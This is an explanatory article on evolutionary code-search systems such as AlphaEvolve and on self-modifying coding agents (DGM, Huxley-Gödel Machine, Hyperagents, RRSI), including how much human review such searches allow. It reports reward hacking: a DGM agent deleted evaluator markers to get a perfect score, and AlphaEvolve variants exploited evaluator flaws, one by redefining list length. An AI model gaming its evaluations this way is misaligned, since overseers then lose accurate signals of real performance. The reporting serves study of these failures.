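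A second project sped up the training of Gemini, the family of models that writes AlphaEvolve's variants. Training depends on *kernels*, small programs that perform heavily used calculations on a chip. One kernel splits large matrix multiplications into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the matrices and the hardware. AlphaEvolve evolved the rule for choosing the size. The search used half of the matrix shapes collected from the kernel's users, and the other half served as a held-out test. The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the rule written by experts. Gemini's total training time fell by 1%, since the kernel accounts for only part of it. The search took days, while engineers had previously needed months.

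The tile rule could slow the kernel but not make its answers wrong. Wrong answers were a risk in another project, where AlphaEvolve edited the low-level code for attention, a central calculation in language models. The evaluator compared every variant with the original on random inputs, and experts then confirmed that the final version, which ran 32% faster, was correct for all inputs.

AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in one of Google's AI chips. The chip's designers confirmed that the change was correct, but software used later in the design process independently found the same simplification.

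A year after the launch, Novikov and colleagues reported that AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool for designing these chips. It had also cut unnecessary storage writes in Google's Spanner database by 20%. In two days, it had found better rules for managing fast temporary memory, work that had previously taken people months.

### Sixty-seven mathematical problems

In November 2025, Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner published a much broader test of AlphaEvolve, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*. It covered 67 problems, most of which ask for an object that makes some quantity as large or as small as possible. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve improved on the best known result for 23 problems, matched it for 36 and fell short on the other eight.

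Most of the improvements were small. In Erdős's minimum overlap problem, a question about splitting whole numbers into two sets, AlphaEvolve had already lowered a bound from 0.380926 to 0.380924. In 11 dimensions, it had found that 593 equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping, one more than the previous record. Gómez-Serrano told Quanta Magazine that an expert might have obtained any one of the results in a few months. His team obtained comparable results in a day or two, often outside their own fields.

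For most problems the team used what they call search mode, in which each variant is a program that gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve the best object found so far. A language model response is slow and takes a lot of compute, but a single one can start a search through millions of objects that takes little. Early in a run, the winning programs tend to make broad changes, while later winners specialise in fine adjustments. The drawback is that people may learn little from the final program about why the object is good.

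In the harder "generalizer mode", a variant must solve a problem for many sizes at once. One success concerned Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction. In a three-dimensional grid with *p* points along each side, AlphaEvolve found a set of

*p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8*

points for every prime *p* that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. With *p* = 5, that is 53 of the 125 points. Another Google system, Deep Think, proved the formula, and a third, AlphaProof, turned the proof into a form that a computer could check. The result was a slight refinement of a known one. In four and five dimensions the proofs were too difficult for AlphaProof, and the mathematicians checked them by hand.

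Advice from the user had a large effect on AlphaEvolve's results. In one experiment, it searched for small Nikodym sets, which are related to Kakeya sets, but did not come close to the best known size. The researchers ran it again and told it only that a set of that size existed. It quickly found much smaller sets and eventually reached the known size. More generally, AlphaEvolve did much better when the user was an expert in the problem.

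The form of the score also affected the search. In one problem, the goal was to arrange cylinders so that they all touch one another. Counting the pairs that touch gives no credit for near misses, so the team scored the distances between cylinders instead, and the search became faster and more successful. They also had to watch for variants that exploited flaws in the evaluator.

For one problem about functions, a cheap model beat the published record for a few dollars, though it needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one. On Nikodym sets, the cheap model could not produce the most elaborate constructions. The authors conclude that AlphaEvolve is good at finding the right combination of standard ideas but is probably unsuited to problems that need a deep new idea.

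Some small objects found this way help prove general results. Google Research's *AI as a research partner* describes work on MAX-4-CUT, the problem of dividing a network into four groups so that as many connections as possible run between groups. Researchers can construct a small network, called a gadget, to prove that even approximate solutions are hard to compute. AlphaEvolve found a gadget with 19 nodes, in which some connections carry up to 1,429 times the weight of others. It gave a stronger limit on how well the problem can be approximated than the previous best.

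### Records that others have beaten or matched

By November 2025, according to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, further work had improved some of the AlphaEvolve results announced in May. For example, AlphaEvolve had raised the record for the largest sum of radii of 26 circles fitted into a square from 2.6340 to 2.6358. In September, *ShinkaEvolve* reported a better arrangement after only 150 evaluations.

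Other methods have also caught up on some problems. *CodeEvolve* (2025) notes that ThetaEvolve, which also trains the model during the search, produced record-level solutions with models whose weights anyone can download. The software company FICO says that in its own comparison, Xpress, a conventional optimization program it sells, surpassed AlphaEvolve on some of the 13 problems that Google had used as showcases.

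AlphaEvolve also lowered the upper bound for an inequality about how a function overlaps with shifted copies of itself, from about 1.5099 to 1.5053, and then to 1.5032 after the researchers told it about a known numerical technique. The mathematician Damek Davis tried a range of other optimization methods and could not improve on this result. Even where conventional software can do as well, AlphaEvolve may save the work of designing a method for each problem, since the team needed no more than a few hours on average to set up a problem.

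### AlphaEvolve as a product

*AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) announced a private trial of AlphaEvolve for businesses in December 2025. On 9 July 2026, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) announced its general release. Google's service sends new variants to the customer, who runs the evaluator on their own computers and returns the scores.

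The Dutch retailer Coolblue used AlphaEvolve to forecast demand. Its evaluator combined accuracy over the next seven and 28 days, and added a strict penalty for forecasts that were too low, which would leave shelves empty. After 200 iterations, the forecasting error had fallen by more than 5%. The payments company Klarna tried nearly 6,000 variants in three weeks and doubled the speed of one of its largest model-training systems. FM Logistic shortened warehouse routes that it had already heavily optimized by 10.4%.

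AlphaEvolve improved the performance of programming tools by 15–20% at the software company JetBrains. Dmitrii Batkovich, the company's director of engineering, says that "engineers still own the benchmark, review, and release decision."

These examples are selected successes. InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* (2026) points out that every figure comes from Google or its customers and that the announcement includes no independent benchmarks. Each example also has a number to optimize, such as distance, speed or forecasting error. Much business software has no such measure, so a company would have to build an evaluator that covers everything it cares about before using AlphaEvolve on that software.

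### OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve

Google has not released AlphaEvolve's code, so *CodeEvolve* had to compare its system with AlphaEvolve's published results. It could test directly against OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, which it calls the two most prominent open-source systems of this kind.

OpenEvolve, by Asankhaya Sharma, follows AlphaEvolve's design closely, including the markers around editable code. *CreativeBench* (2026) ran it with standard settings, which kept up to 1,000 programs on five islands and moved some between islands every 50 generations. OpenEvolve can also evolve text. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) stored a prompt inside a Python file, marked it as editable and ran OpenEvolve for 50 iterations. One run started from a prompt that GEPA had already improved.

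ShinkaEvolve comes from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and aims to find good programs with fewer evaluations. One of its rules gives each program a weight, which determines its chance of becoming a parent:

*weight = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−λ(F − median)</sup>) × 1 / (1 + N)*

*F* is the program's score, *median* is the middle score on its island, *λ* controls how strongly the rule favours high scores, and *N* is the number of offspring the program already has. A program with the median score starts with a weight of 0.5. After nine offspring its weight is 0.05, so the search moves on to programs it has explored less.

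ShinkaEvolve also learns which language models to use. It credits a model when its variant beats both the parent and the starting program. The credit rises faster than the gain, so one large improvement counts for more than several small ones of the same total size. Every few generations, a model summarises what has worked so far as advice, which ShinkaEvolve adds to later prompts.

Sakana AI tested these choices on the circle problem. Always using the top scorer as the parent worked well at first but soon stalled, while the weighted rule kept producing better programs. Repeatedly mutating the starting program did worst, although *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) disputes how much code evolution gains over simpler methods. Filtering out near-copies by numerical similarity helped considerably, but asking a second model to judge them added little.

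On ten programming-contest problems, ShinkaEvolve improved solutions from another AI system by about 2.3% on average. In one contest, the improvement would have moved the entry from fifth place to second. The changes usually stayed close to the starting code, though stronger human solutions suggested that much larger gains were possible. A good starting program can therefore limit a search as well as help it.

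### Coding agents as the mutation step

In AlphaEvolve's original design, the model cannot run its edit before submitting it, so a small mistake can waste an attempt. ShinkaEvolve catches some of these mistakes. If an edit does not fit the file or changes protected code, the search sends the error back to the model and requests a new edit. NVIDIA's AVO, which gives the mutation step to a coding agent, can catch more of them. Each variant then takes more model calls, but fewer variants should fail because of simple mistakes.

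Coding agents can also start an evolutionary search from outside the loop. With its July 2026 release, Google published an add-on that lets agents such as Claude Code use AlphaEvolve. When a programmer asks an agent to improve a piece of code, the agent can now hand the job to AlphaEvolve.

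## Agents that rewrite their own code

A coding agent that writes variants is itself a program, so a search can improve it too. One method, Automated Design of Agentic Systems (ADAS), which Shengran Hu, Cong Lu and Jeff Clune introduced in 2024, uses a *meta-agent* to write new agents. An evaluator scores them on a benchmark, and the meta-agent uses the results to write the next ones. The meta-agent itself stays as humans wrote it, and the agents it writes don't help design their successors, even if they become better at programming.

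A self-modifying agent both solves tasks and edits its own code. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) groups several such systems, including Gödel Agent (2024), which alters its code while running, and Live-SWE-Agent (2025), which makes itself new tools in the middle of a software task. The later designs below build on a third system, the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), which Zhang, Hu and colleagues introduced in a 2025 paper of the same name.

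### Proof and testing

The name refers to an older idea, the *Gödel machine*, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described in 2003. It is a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement. As Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) explain in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, a part of the program called the proof searcher works while the program carries out its tasks. It looks for a formal proof that some change to the code would increase the program's expected reward. When it finds one, the program makes the change permanently. The theory takes into account that the time spent looking for proofs isn't spent earning reward.

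*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that a workable self-rewriting agent was out of reach until capable language-model agents arrived. Even with those agents, Zhang and colleagues think most changes to an AI system cannot, in practice, be proven beneficial. For example, even a seemingly useful addition, such as a tool for running tests, may confuse a coding agent if the tool was made for a different setup. The effect depends on the task and on how the underlying model was trained.

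The DGM therefore makes the change first and tests the result on a coding benchmark. This gives up the Gödel machine's guarantee, because a change that raises the score may do harm elsewhere.

### One iteration of the DGM

The first agent in the archive was deliberately simple. It was a language model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a command line and a file editor that could only show or overwrite whole files. Each iteration has five steps.

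**Choosing a parent.** Every agent in the archive gets a weight:

*weight = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−10(a − 0.5)</sup>) × 1 / (1 + n)*

Here *a* is the share of benchmark tasks the agent solves, and *n* is the number of its children that can still edit code. An agent's chance of becoming the next parent is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The rule resembles ShinkaEvolve's, but it compares each score with a fixed 50% instead of the median. With three agents in the archive, it works out like this:

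| Agent | Tasks solved | Working children | First factor | Second factor | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 0 | 0.047 | 1 | 0.047 | 17% |
| B | 40% | 1 | 0.269 | 0.5 | 0.134 | 48% |
| C | 50% | 4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.100 | 35% |

C has the highest score, but B is the most likely parent because the search has explored it less. A's chance of being chosen is small but never falls to zero. The rule excludes only agents with a perfect score.

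A separate model, OpenAI's o1, receives the parent agent's code, the log of a task the parent failed, the parent's attempted fix and the test results. Zhang and colleagues used o1 because it reasoned better than the other models available to them.

**Proposing a feature.** o1 uses this material to pick one improvement, which it writes up as a request to a software engineer. It is instructed to propose a general improvement to the agent's coding ability, not a fix for a particular task or project. The material includes the benchmark's private tests, so o1 could in principle have put answers into a proposal. Zhang and colleagues checked the logs and code changes by hand and found no sign of this.

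The parent agent receives the request as an ordinary programming task, except that it edits a copy of its own code. The edited copy becomes the new agent.

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from Python projects, the new agent first tries 10 tasks. If it shows that it can edit code, it tries another 50. These 60 tasks come from just two projects, Django and Sphinx. An agent that solves more than 40% of them and ranks among the top two in the archive tries 140 more.

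The rule for entering the archive is unusually permissive. A new agent joins, whatever its score, if it still runs and can still edit a codebase. It can do worse than its parent or have lost some other useful ability. The search discards agents that cannot edit code because they could never produce a child. In the SWE-bench run, 51.3% of the new agents qualified.

This let the search recover from setbacks. Two ancestors of the best agent on SWE-bench, at iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents, but each later had a descendant that beat every earlier agent.

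The agents cannot edit the archive or the rule for choosing parents, but they can sometimes affect a score through their own code. In a side experiment, one agent reached a perfect score by deleting markers that the evaluator relied on.

### What the DGM changed, and by how much

After 80 iterations, which took about two weeks, the DGM raised its score on SWE-bench tasks from 20.0% to 50.0%. Zhang and colleagues also ran it on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in six languages, using OpenAI's o3-mini to attempt the tasks. Its score on the full benchmark rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

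These figures date from May 2025, and the models behind them are even older. By September 2026, a standard scaffold running Claude Opus 4.8 solved 82.0% of SWE-bench Verified before any search began (Xia, Han and colleagues, 2026, *RRSI*). The DGM's results are now mainly useful as evidence about the method.

Many of the changes were ordinary software engineering. The agents became able to view selected lines of a file and to replace one passage instead of rewriting the whole file. They also began to make several attempts at a task, take earlier attempts into account in later ones, and use a model to choose the best. Some of the gain therefore came from doing more work per task, and the better agents cost more to run than the first one.

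How an agent implemented an idea mattered as much as the idea. Two agents tried to make file editing more precise. One added separate modes for editing lines and smaller pieces of text, and a check that rejected an edit if the beginning or end of the file changed too much. The other added a single command that replaces a passage if the exact text occurs exactly once in the file, and otherwise reports an error. A large group of later improvements descended from this second agent, number 24 in the archive.

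To find out which parts of the DGM mattered, Zhang and colleagues removed them one at a time. The Polyglot scores here come from a 50-task subset, on which the first agent scored 14.0%:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always chooses the top scorer as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| First agent makes every edit, as in ADAS | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, so each edit starts from the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

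The full search gained 30 points on SWE-bench. It still gained 19 when the first agent made every edit, so self-modification accounts for roughly the other 11. Without an archive of earlier versions, an agent that edits itself can't go back after a bad change, and the search gained only three points.

The comparison is limited by unequal budgets, since the full DGM run cost about $22,000 and the versions without self-modification or without an archive cost about $10,000 each. However, three runs of the full DGM on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, which suggests that its lead there was not due to chance alone.

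The evolved agents also carried over to other models and benchmarks, but unevenly:

| Where the agent evolved | Where it was tested | First agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
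| Polyglot | Polyglot with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The agent evolved on SWE-bench did nearly as well on Polyglot as the agent evolved on Polyglot itself, which is good evidence against simple memorisation. The Polyglot agent's advantage over the initial agent almost disappeared with a stronger model. Switching the initial agent from o3-mini to Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised its Polyglot score to 32.0%, slightly more than the whole search had achieved.

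### Judging an agent by its descendants

The DGM favours parents that score well, on the assumption that a better programmer is also better at improving its own code. Wang and colleagues tested this assumption by comparing each agent's score in completed searches with the best result among its descendants. The scores that guide the DGM correlated only weakly with those results, at 0.29 on a 60-task SWE-bench subset and 0.38 on Polyglot.

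Their alternative, the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), scores the agent's whole *clade*. The biologist Julian Huxley used this word for an ancestor and all its descendants. The estimate is the share of tests that the clade has passed:

*clade score = tests passed by the agent and its descendants / tests taken by the agent and its descendants*

Suppose the archive contains these two agents:

| Agent | Own tests passed | Descendants' tests passed | Own score | Clade score |
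|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 of 60 | 60 of 180 | 50% | 37.5% |
| B | 24 of 60 | 63 of 120 | 40% | 48.3% |

A is the better programmer, but its descendants have got worse while B's have improved, so the HGM would favour B as a parent. For each agent, it draws a random number from a range around the clade score and picks the agent with the highest draw. It does this instead of picking the highest clade score because a new clade's score may be based on very few tests. The range is wider when there is less evidence, and it narrows as the budget runs out.

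The HGM also separates making agents from testing them. The DGM runs a full batch of tests on each new agent straight away, even if the agent fails the first nine. The HGM runs one test at a time and tests agents that are doing well more often. It creates a new agent only when the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. After 800 tests, that allows about 55 agents, with fewer than 15 tests each on average.

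Wang and colleagues prove that a search could make the same decisions as the original Gödel machine if it knew exactly how good the best agent in each clade would eventually be. The theorem assumes that tests are repeatable, that proofs use none of the budget and that every self-modification uses one unit of it. In practice, a search can only estimate how good the best agent in a clade will be. On the 60-task subset, the estimate's correlation with later success was 0.78 when results based on more tests were given more weight, and 0.51 when all results were weighted equally. The equally weighted correlation was only slightly higher than the 0.44 for SICA, another self-improving coding agent.

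All three systems then started from the same agent, which solved 40% of the subset. With a budget of 800 tests, the DGM reached 53.3% and the HGM 56.7%. SICA reached 50.0%, but it ran into repeated errors after 360 tests. The HGM solved only two more of the 60 tasks than the DGM, but it used less than half the processor time.

In a longer run on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the HGM improved an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini from 53.2% to 61.4%. On 207 tasks from a related benchmark that the search had not used, the evolved agent solved 40.1%, compared with 34.8% for the first agent. SWE-agent, a leading scaffold designed by people, did about as well as the evolved agent with the same model, solving 39.6%, or one task fewer.

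In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (November 2026), agents try out a range of modifications, read the code that implements them and combine the compatible ones, without testing each new agent on benchmark tasks to decide what to keep.

### Editing the improvement procedure

In both the DGM and ADAS, people set part of the process that decides what to change, and that part stays the same throughout the search. In the DGM, o1 follows a handwritten prompt to turn a failure into a request for a change to the agent. Self-modification works for coding agents because solving the benchmark and editing the agent are both programming tasks. An agent that got better at writing poetry would not necessarily get better at editing its own code.

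In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put this part of the process under the agents' control. The team, mainly from the University of British Columbia and Meta, published the paper in March and revised it in November. A *hyperagent* is a single program that contains both a task agent, which does the work, and a meta-agent, which edits the program, including its own code. The meta-agent receives the code, the results of earlier evaluations and the number of iterations left, and may change anything in the program. The evaluator and the rule for choosing parents stayed fixed in the main experiments.

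On coding, this freedom brought no clear advantage. Hyperagents rose from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark, a gain similar to the DGM's. The difference appeared in two other areas. One was predicting whether a machine-learning conference had accepted a paper. The other was writing reward functions, which are formulas that tell a simulated robot during training how well it is doing. The table gives median scores from five runs, on held-out tests:

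| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| DGM in its original form | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DGM adapted to these tasks by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta-agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

During the search, agents wrote rewards for making a robot walk forward. In the held-out test, they had to make it raise its body as high as possible. The evolved agents almost always got the robot to jump, while the adapted DGM often only got it to stand tall.

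The first agent scored zero on paper review because it did not give its answers in the required format, so part of the gain came from fixing that. Hyperagents' lead over the hand-adapted DGM was not statistically significant in either area. The hyperagents seem to have found for themselves roughly what an engineer would otherwise have had to build.

The meta-agents built useful tools for themselves. One wrote a tracker that recorded each generation's score and calculated whether recent generations were better than earlier ones. They also saved notes for later generations. In one note, the agent recorded that generation 55 judged papers most accurately but was too harsh, that generation 64 was better balanced, and that a later correction had gone too far, with 94% of papers accepted. It then planned a new prompt with explicit grounds for rejection.

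To test whether these tools would help on other tasks, the researchers moved evolved hyperagents to a new one, grading solutions to Olympiad maths problems. They froze the meta-agent and gave it 50 iterations to produce a better task agent. The original meta-agent had a median gain of zero, as did meta-agents from the hand-adapted DGM, while evolved hyperagents gained 0.630. Moving only the evolved meta-agent gave nearly all of that gain, 0.620, while moving only the evolved task agent gave 0.100. The skill that transferred was therefore skill at improving agents. The task agents again started at zero, so some of that skill may have been noticing and fixing badly formatted answers.

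### Smaller gains on stronger agents

Google's Regularized Recursive Self-Improvement (RRSI), from September 2026, starts with much stronger agents and is less self-referential. According to *Do Self-Improving Vision-Language Agents Really Learn to See?* (2026), the accepted changes and their history shape later proposals, but the outer improvement procedure stays fixed. In that respect, RRSI is closer to ADAS than to the DGM.

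Its main concern is overfitting, which also affects prompt searches. A search over scaffolds can also keep adding machinery that helps only on its own tasks. Xia and colleagues limit both problems in several ways:

- Later proposals may contain fewer separate edits than early ones, which makes it easier to see which edit helped.
- A model reads each proposed change before it gets a score, and rejects changes that contain task names, answers or other details specific to the benchmark.
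- A new scaffold may not fall below the best score so far by more than the normal variation between repeated runs.
- The search suggests removing components that have stopped producing gains.

There is also a rule about cost. When a change improves the score by more than the normal variation, the search accepts it only if

*increase in cost ≤ β₀ + β₁ × gain in score*

Cost is the number of tokens the agent uses, *β₀* is the increase allowed for almost no gain, and *β₁* is the further increase allowed for each point gained. If *β₀* were 5% and *β₁* were 10% per point, an agent that gained three points could use up to 35% more tokens.

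With Claude Opus 4.8, the search raised the score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, from 74.2% to 80.2%. Xia and colleagues then ran the evolved scaffold on SWE-bench Verified, which the search had not used, and the score rose from 82.0% to 83.8%, a gain of nine tasks out of 500.

An experiment on office work shows why they report the smaller number too. The search used a set of legal tasks, and three other benchmarks served as held-out tests:

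| Version | Legal tasks used in the search | Average on the other benchmarks | Tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting scaffold | 89.4 | 39.7 | 1.56 million |
| Search without the limits | 92.8 | 40.3 | 3.80 million |
| RRSI | 90.5 | 43.6 | 2.42 million |

Without the limits, the search looked three times as successful on its own tasks but gained almost nothing elsewhere. The resulting agent used more than twice as many tokens as the original. Two of four earlier methods that the team ran for comparison scored below the starting scaffold on the held-out benchmarks.

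A language model graded most of these tasks, so an agent might have gained by writing in a style that the model scored highly. The researchers also tested RRSI on engineering designs, which simulators graded. The gain on the held-out engineering benchmark was 4.3 points, so writing style is unlikely to explain the results as a whole.

### Whether the gains compound

Gains compound if each improvement makes later ones larger or easier to find. A rising score alone doesn't show this, because any successful search produces one, even one whose designer never changes.

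The DGM offers some evidence that self-improvement compounds. When its agents edited themselves, 51.3% of the new agents could still edit code. When the first agent made every edit instead, the figure was 32.5%, and progress slowed early in the run. The transfer experiment in *Hyperagents* is stronger evidence that an agent can become better at improving agents, because it measures that skill on a new task with the meta-agent frozen.

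The most direct test of whether improvements compound was inconclusive. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues gave hyperagents 200 iterations on maths grading, with self-modification switched on throughout. Those that began with earlier improvements reached a median of 0.640, compared with 0.610 for those that started from scratch, but the difference was not statistically significant. The earlier improvements gave a faster start, but most of that advantage disappeared with more iterations. The researchers state that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement".

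Across systems, the gains in points have mostly become smaller as the starting agents have become stronger. Part of this is arithmetic, as an agent that already solves 82% of tasks cannot gain 30 points. The last column below corrects for that by giving the share of the original failures that the search removed:

| System and model | Benchmark | Used in the search? | Before | After | Failures removed |
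|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGM, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench Verified (subset) | Yes | 20.0% | 50.0% | 38% |
| HGM, GPT-5 mini | SWE-bench Verified | Yes | 53.2% | 61.4% | 18% |
| RRSI, Gemini 3.5 Flash | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Yes | 64.6% | 78.7% | 40% |
| RRSI, Claude Opus 4.8 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Yes | 74.2% | 80.2% | 23% |
| RRSI, Gemini 3.5 Flash | SWE-bench Verified | No | 76.8% | 79.0% | 9% |
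| RRSI, Claude Opus 4.8 | SWE-bench Verified | No | 82.0% | 83.8% | 10% |

This measure shows no steady decline. The larger difference is between benchmarks that the search used and those it did not. The systems also differ in their methods, budgets and starting scaffolds. The DGM, for example, began with an agent that lacked a basic way to edit part of a file. The table does not show whether a longer run of any one system would level off, and Zhang and colleagues leave this open for the DGM.

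Improvement in these systems may be limited because they all keep the model's weights fixed, and their main experiments also keep the tasks and the rule for choosing parents fixed. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) argues that self-revision levels off whenever the set of changes an agent can reach stays the same, and can keep accelerating only if that set keeps growing. It finds that current coding agents level off, both on a benchmark and in production. But programmers who worked before AI tools existed levelled off in the same way, so the data cannot show that a fixed set of possible changes is the cause.

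## How fast the searches run and what people review

Even if the gains from self-improvement level off, a search can still produce more variants than its designers have time to read. How many more depends on how quickly the language model writes variants and the evaluator scores them.

### Times, volumes and costs

A search may test a candidate every few seconds or every few hours. On Hemberg and colleagues' toy algebra problem, a search with GPT-3.5 completed 300 evaluations in about twelve minutes, or one every 2.4 seconds. The DGM built and tested 80 agents in about two weeks, or one every four hours.

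Testing is often the slow part. *InterEvolve* (2026) describes a search over programs that score a simulated humanoid robot's movements. Each round takes the language model one or two minutes and the simulator 16 to 34. Zhang and colleagues estimate that testing a single DGM agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350. ELITE, the method in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, skips these tests during the search. The paper also reports running the DGM and the HGM with the same inexpensive model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to compare their speeds.

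In this table, the time per variant is an average over the whole run, and a dash marks a missing figure:

| Search | Time per variant | Variants per run | Length of run | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy algebra problem, GPT-3.5 | 2.4 seconds | 300 | 12 minutes | – |
| Prompt searches | – | 550–800 (Promptbreeder) | – | $14 (GEPA) |
| *InterEvolve*, robot rewards | 17–36 minutes | 5 | 1.5–3 hours | – |
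| AlphaEvolve, long runs | Seconds | Tens of thousands | Several days | – |
| DGM, 2025 | 4 hours | 80 | 2 weeks | $22,000 |
| DGM, 2026 | 1.7 hours | 25 | 43 hours | $45 |
| HGM, 2026 | 16 minutes | 59 | 16 hours | $30 |
| ELITE, 2026 | 4 minutes | 80 | 5 hours | $8 |

The budget of the first DGM run could now pay for hundreds of runs like the later one, although the two are not directly comparable because the later run made fewer agents and used a much cheaper model. Searches over ordinary programs can cost even less. In *AgenticEvolve* (2026), model fees averaged at most $4.50 a run for every combination of model and task.

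AlphaEvolve is fast because it works on many variants at once. A four-day run that produces 20,000 programs averages one every 17 seconds. According to Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference*, a run of the commercial version makes 100 programs by default, one at a time, and stops after 24 hours. Customers can raise the limits to 100,000 programs, 30 at a time, over seven days. A run that reached those limits would average one program every six seconds.

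### How long it would take to read every change

AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* reports that reviewers who read faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour found fewer defects per line of code. In the study, 50 developers at Cisco reviewed every change to a conferencing product over ten months ending in May 2006. The article also recommends stopping after about an hour, because concentration drops. The makers of the review software ran the study, and people had written all the code, so the rate is only a rough guide for evolved programs.

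Suppose that an AlphaEvolve run produces 20,000 variants and that each one changes 20 lines:

*20,000 × 20 = 400,000 lines*

*400,000 ÷ 400 = 1,000 hours*

That is about six months of full-time work for one person. Finishing during a four-day run would take about 30 people reading eight hours a day. If the search had to wait for a person to approve each variant, the run would take six weeks instead of four days, even with reviewers working around the clock.

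Some of the reading would be repetitive. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues recorded 121 runs of four program-search systems for *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026). In a typical run, about 30% of the added lines were identical to lines the same lineage had deleted earlier. A tool that hid those lines would shorten the reading, but hundreds of hours would remain.

The DGM makes larger changes, but far fewer of them. Zhang and colleagues print the six changes that led to their best SWE-bench agent, and these average a little over 100 lines each, including tests. Allowing 150 lines for every agent in the run gives:

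*80 × 150 = 12,000 lines*

*12,000 ÷ 400 = 30 hours*

Spread over two weeks, that is about three hours each working day. The next table compares the reading time with the length of the run, and assumes that ELITE's changes are as long as the DGM's:

| Search | Variants | Lines changed in each | Time to read them all | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | 20,000 | 20 | 1,000 hours | 96 hours |
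| DGM, 2025 | 80 | 150 | 30 hours | 336 hours |
| ELITE | 80 | 150 | 30 hours | 5 hours |

One reviewer could therefore keep up with the original DGM, and could easily keep up with a robot search that makes five programs in an afternoon. A long AlphaEvolve run would occupy a team of about 30 reviewers. ELITE makes about as many changes as the DGM did, but so quickly that one reviewer would fall behind. One reviewer could read the programs from a smaller search after the run, if not during it. The runs that Pelleriti and colleagues recorded typically produced about 100 programs, which would take five hours to read at 20 changed lines each.

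A person could also read several hundred short prompts in an afternoon, but would learn less from them, because a prompt's wording often gives little idea of how well it works. Promptbreeder's winning prompt, for example, was "SOLUTION".

### What the mathematicians looked at

In a May 2026 Google DeepMind study by Bäuerle and colleagues, 11 mathematicians started an average of over 200 AlphaEvolve experiments each, which produced more programs than they could read. The researchers saw little value in showing them every program, so they built a dashboard that summarised each run. It showed how many programs AlphaEvolve had written and how many had failed, charted the best score, and traced which programs descended from which.

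A flat line on the dashboard usually meant that something had broken. If the run was working, the participants studied the shape of the score curve. Very small gains could be luck or rounding error, while a larger jump suggested a new strategy. They often knew in advance what score would be interesting, and could judge whether the run was likely to reach it.

People can't tell from a rising score whether a search has made progress or found an exploit. One participant said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". In one experiment, a variant created a new kind of list and redefined "length" for it. An evaluator that uses that length to count items could count a thousand points in a list of ten.

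To catch such tricks, the participants examined the mathematical objects themselves, not just the scores, and ran sanity checks on promising results. Sometimes they let a run continue to see whether a simpler solution would appear. The study draws on interviews, messages and usage logs but does not count the tricks, so it cannot show how many went unnoticed.

Before each run, the participants also had help from a *critique agent*, a language model with a list of exploits that the AlphaEvolve team had already seen. During the quick trial, it described the experiment in plain English and flagged possible flaws in the setup. Bäuerle and colleagues report that it was good at identifying common exploits in advance, but new ones still often appeared once the search began. They also say there is limited evidence that their support tools, many of which were simple first versions, are effective.

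Participants therefore treated early runs as tests of the evaluator and changed the scoring before the next run. Some added penalties, or a second score to check the first, such as the score of the best result that broke no rules.

They also rewrote evaluators to guide the search better. One participant wanted to cut every edge of a shape with as few flat slices as possible. The score counted only the slices, so a variant that cut almost every edge with five slices got no credit for coming close. After a member of the AlphaEvolve team pointed this out, the participant suggested partial scores for variants that cut most of the edges, but warned that cutting 99% of them is a very different problem from cutting them all. The team member then proposed a high penalty for each missed edge, so the search could pass through incomplete solutions while still preferring complete ones.

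The AI assistant sometimes damaged the rest of the evaluation code when a participant asked it to update one function. Participants also had trouble remembering how their many similar experiments differed, and asked for a better record of the changes.

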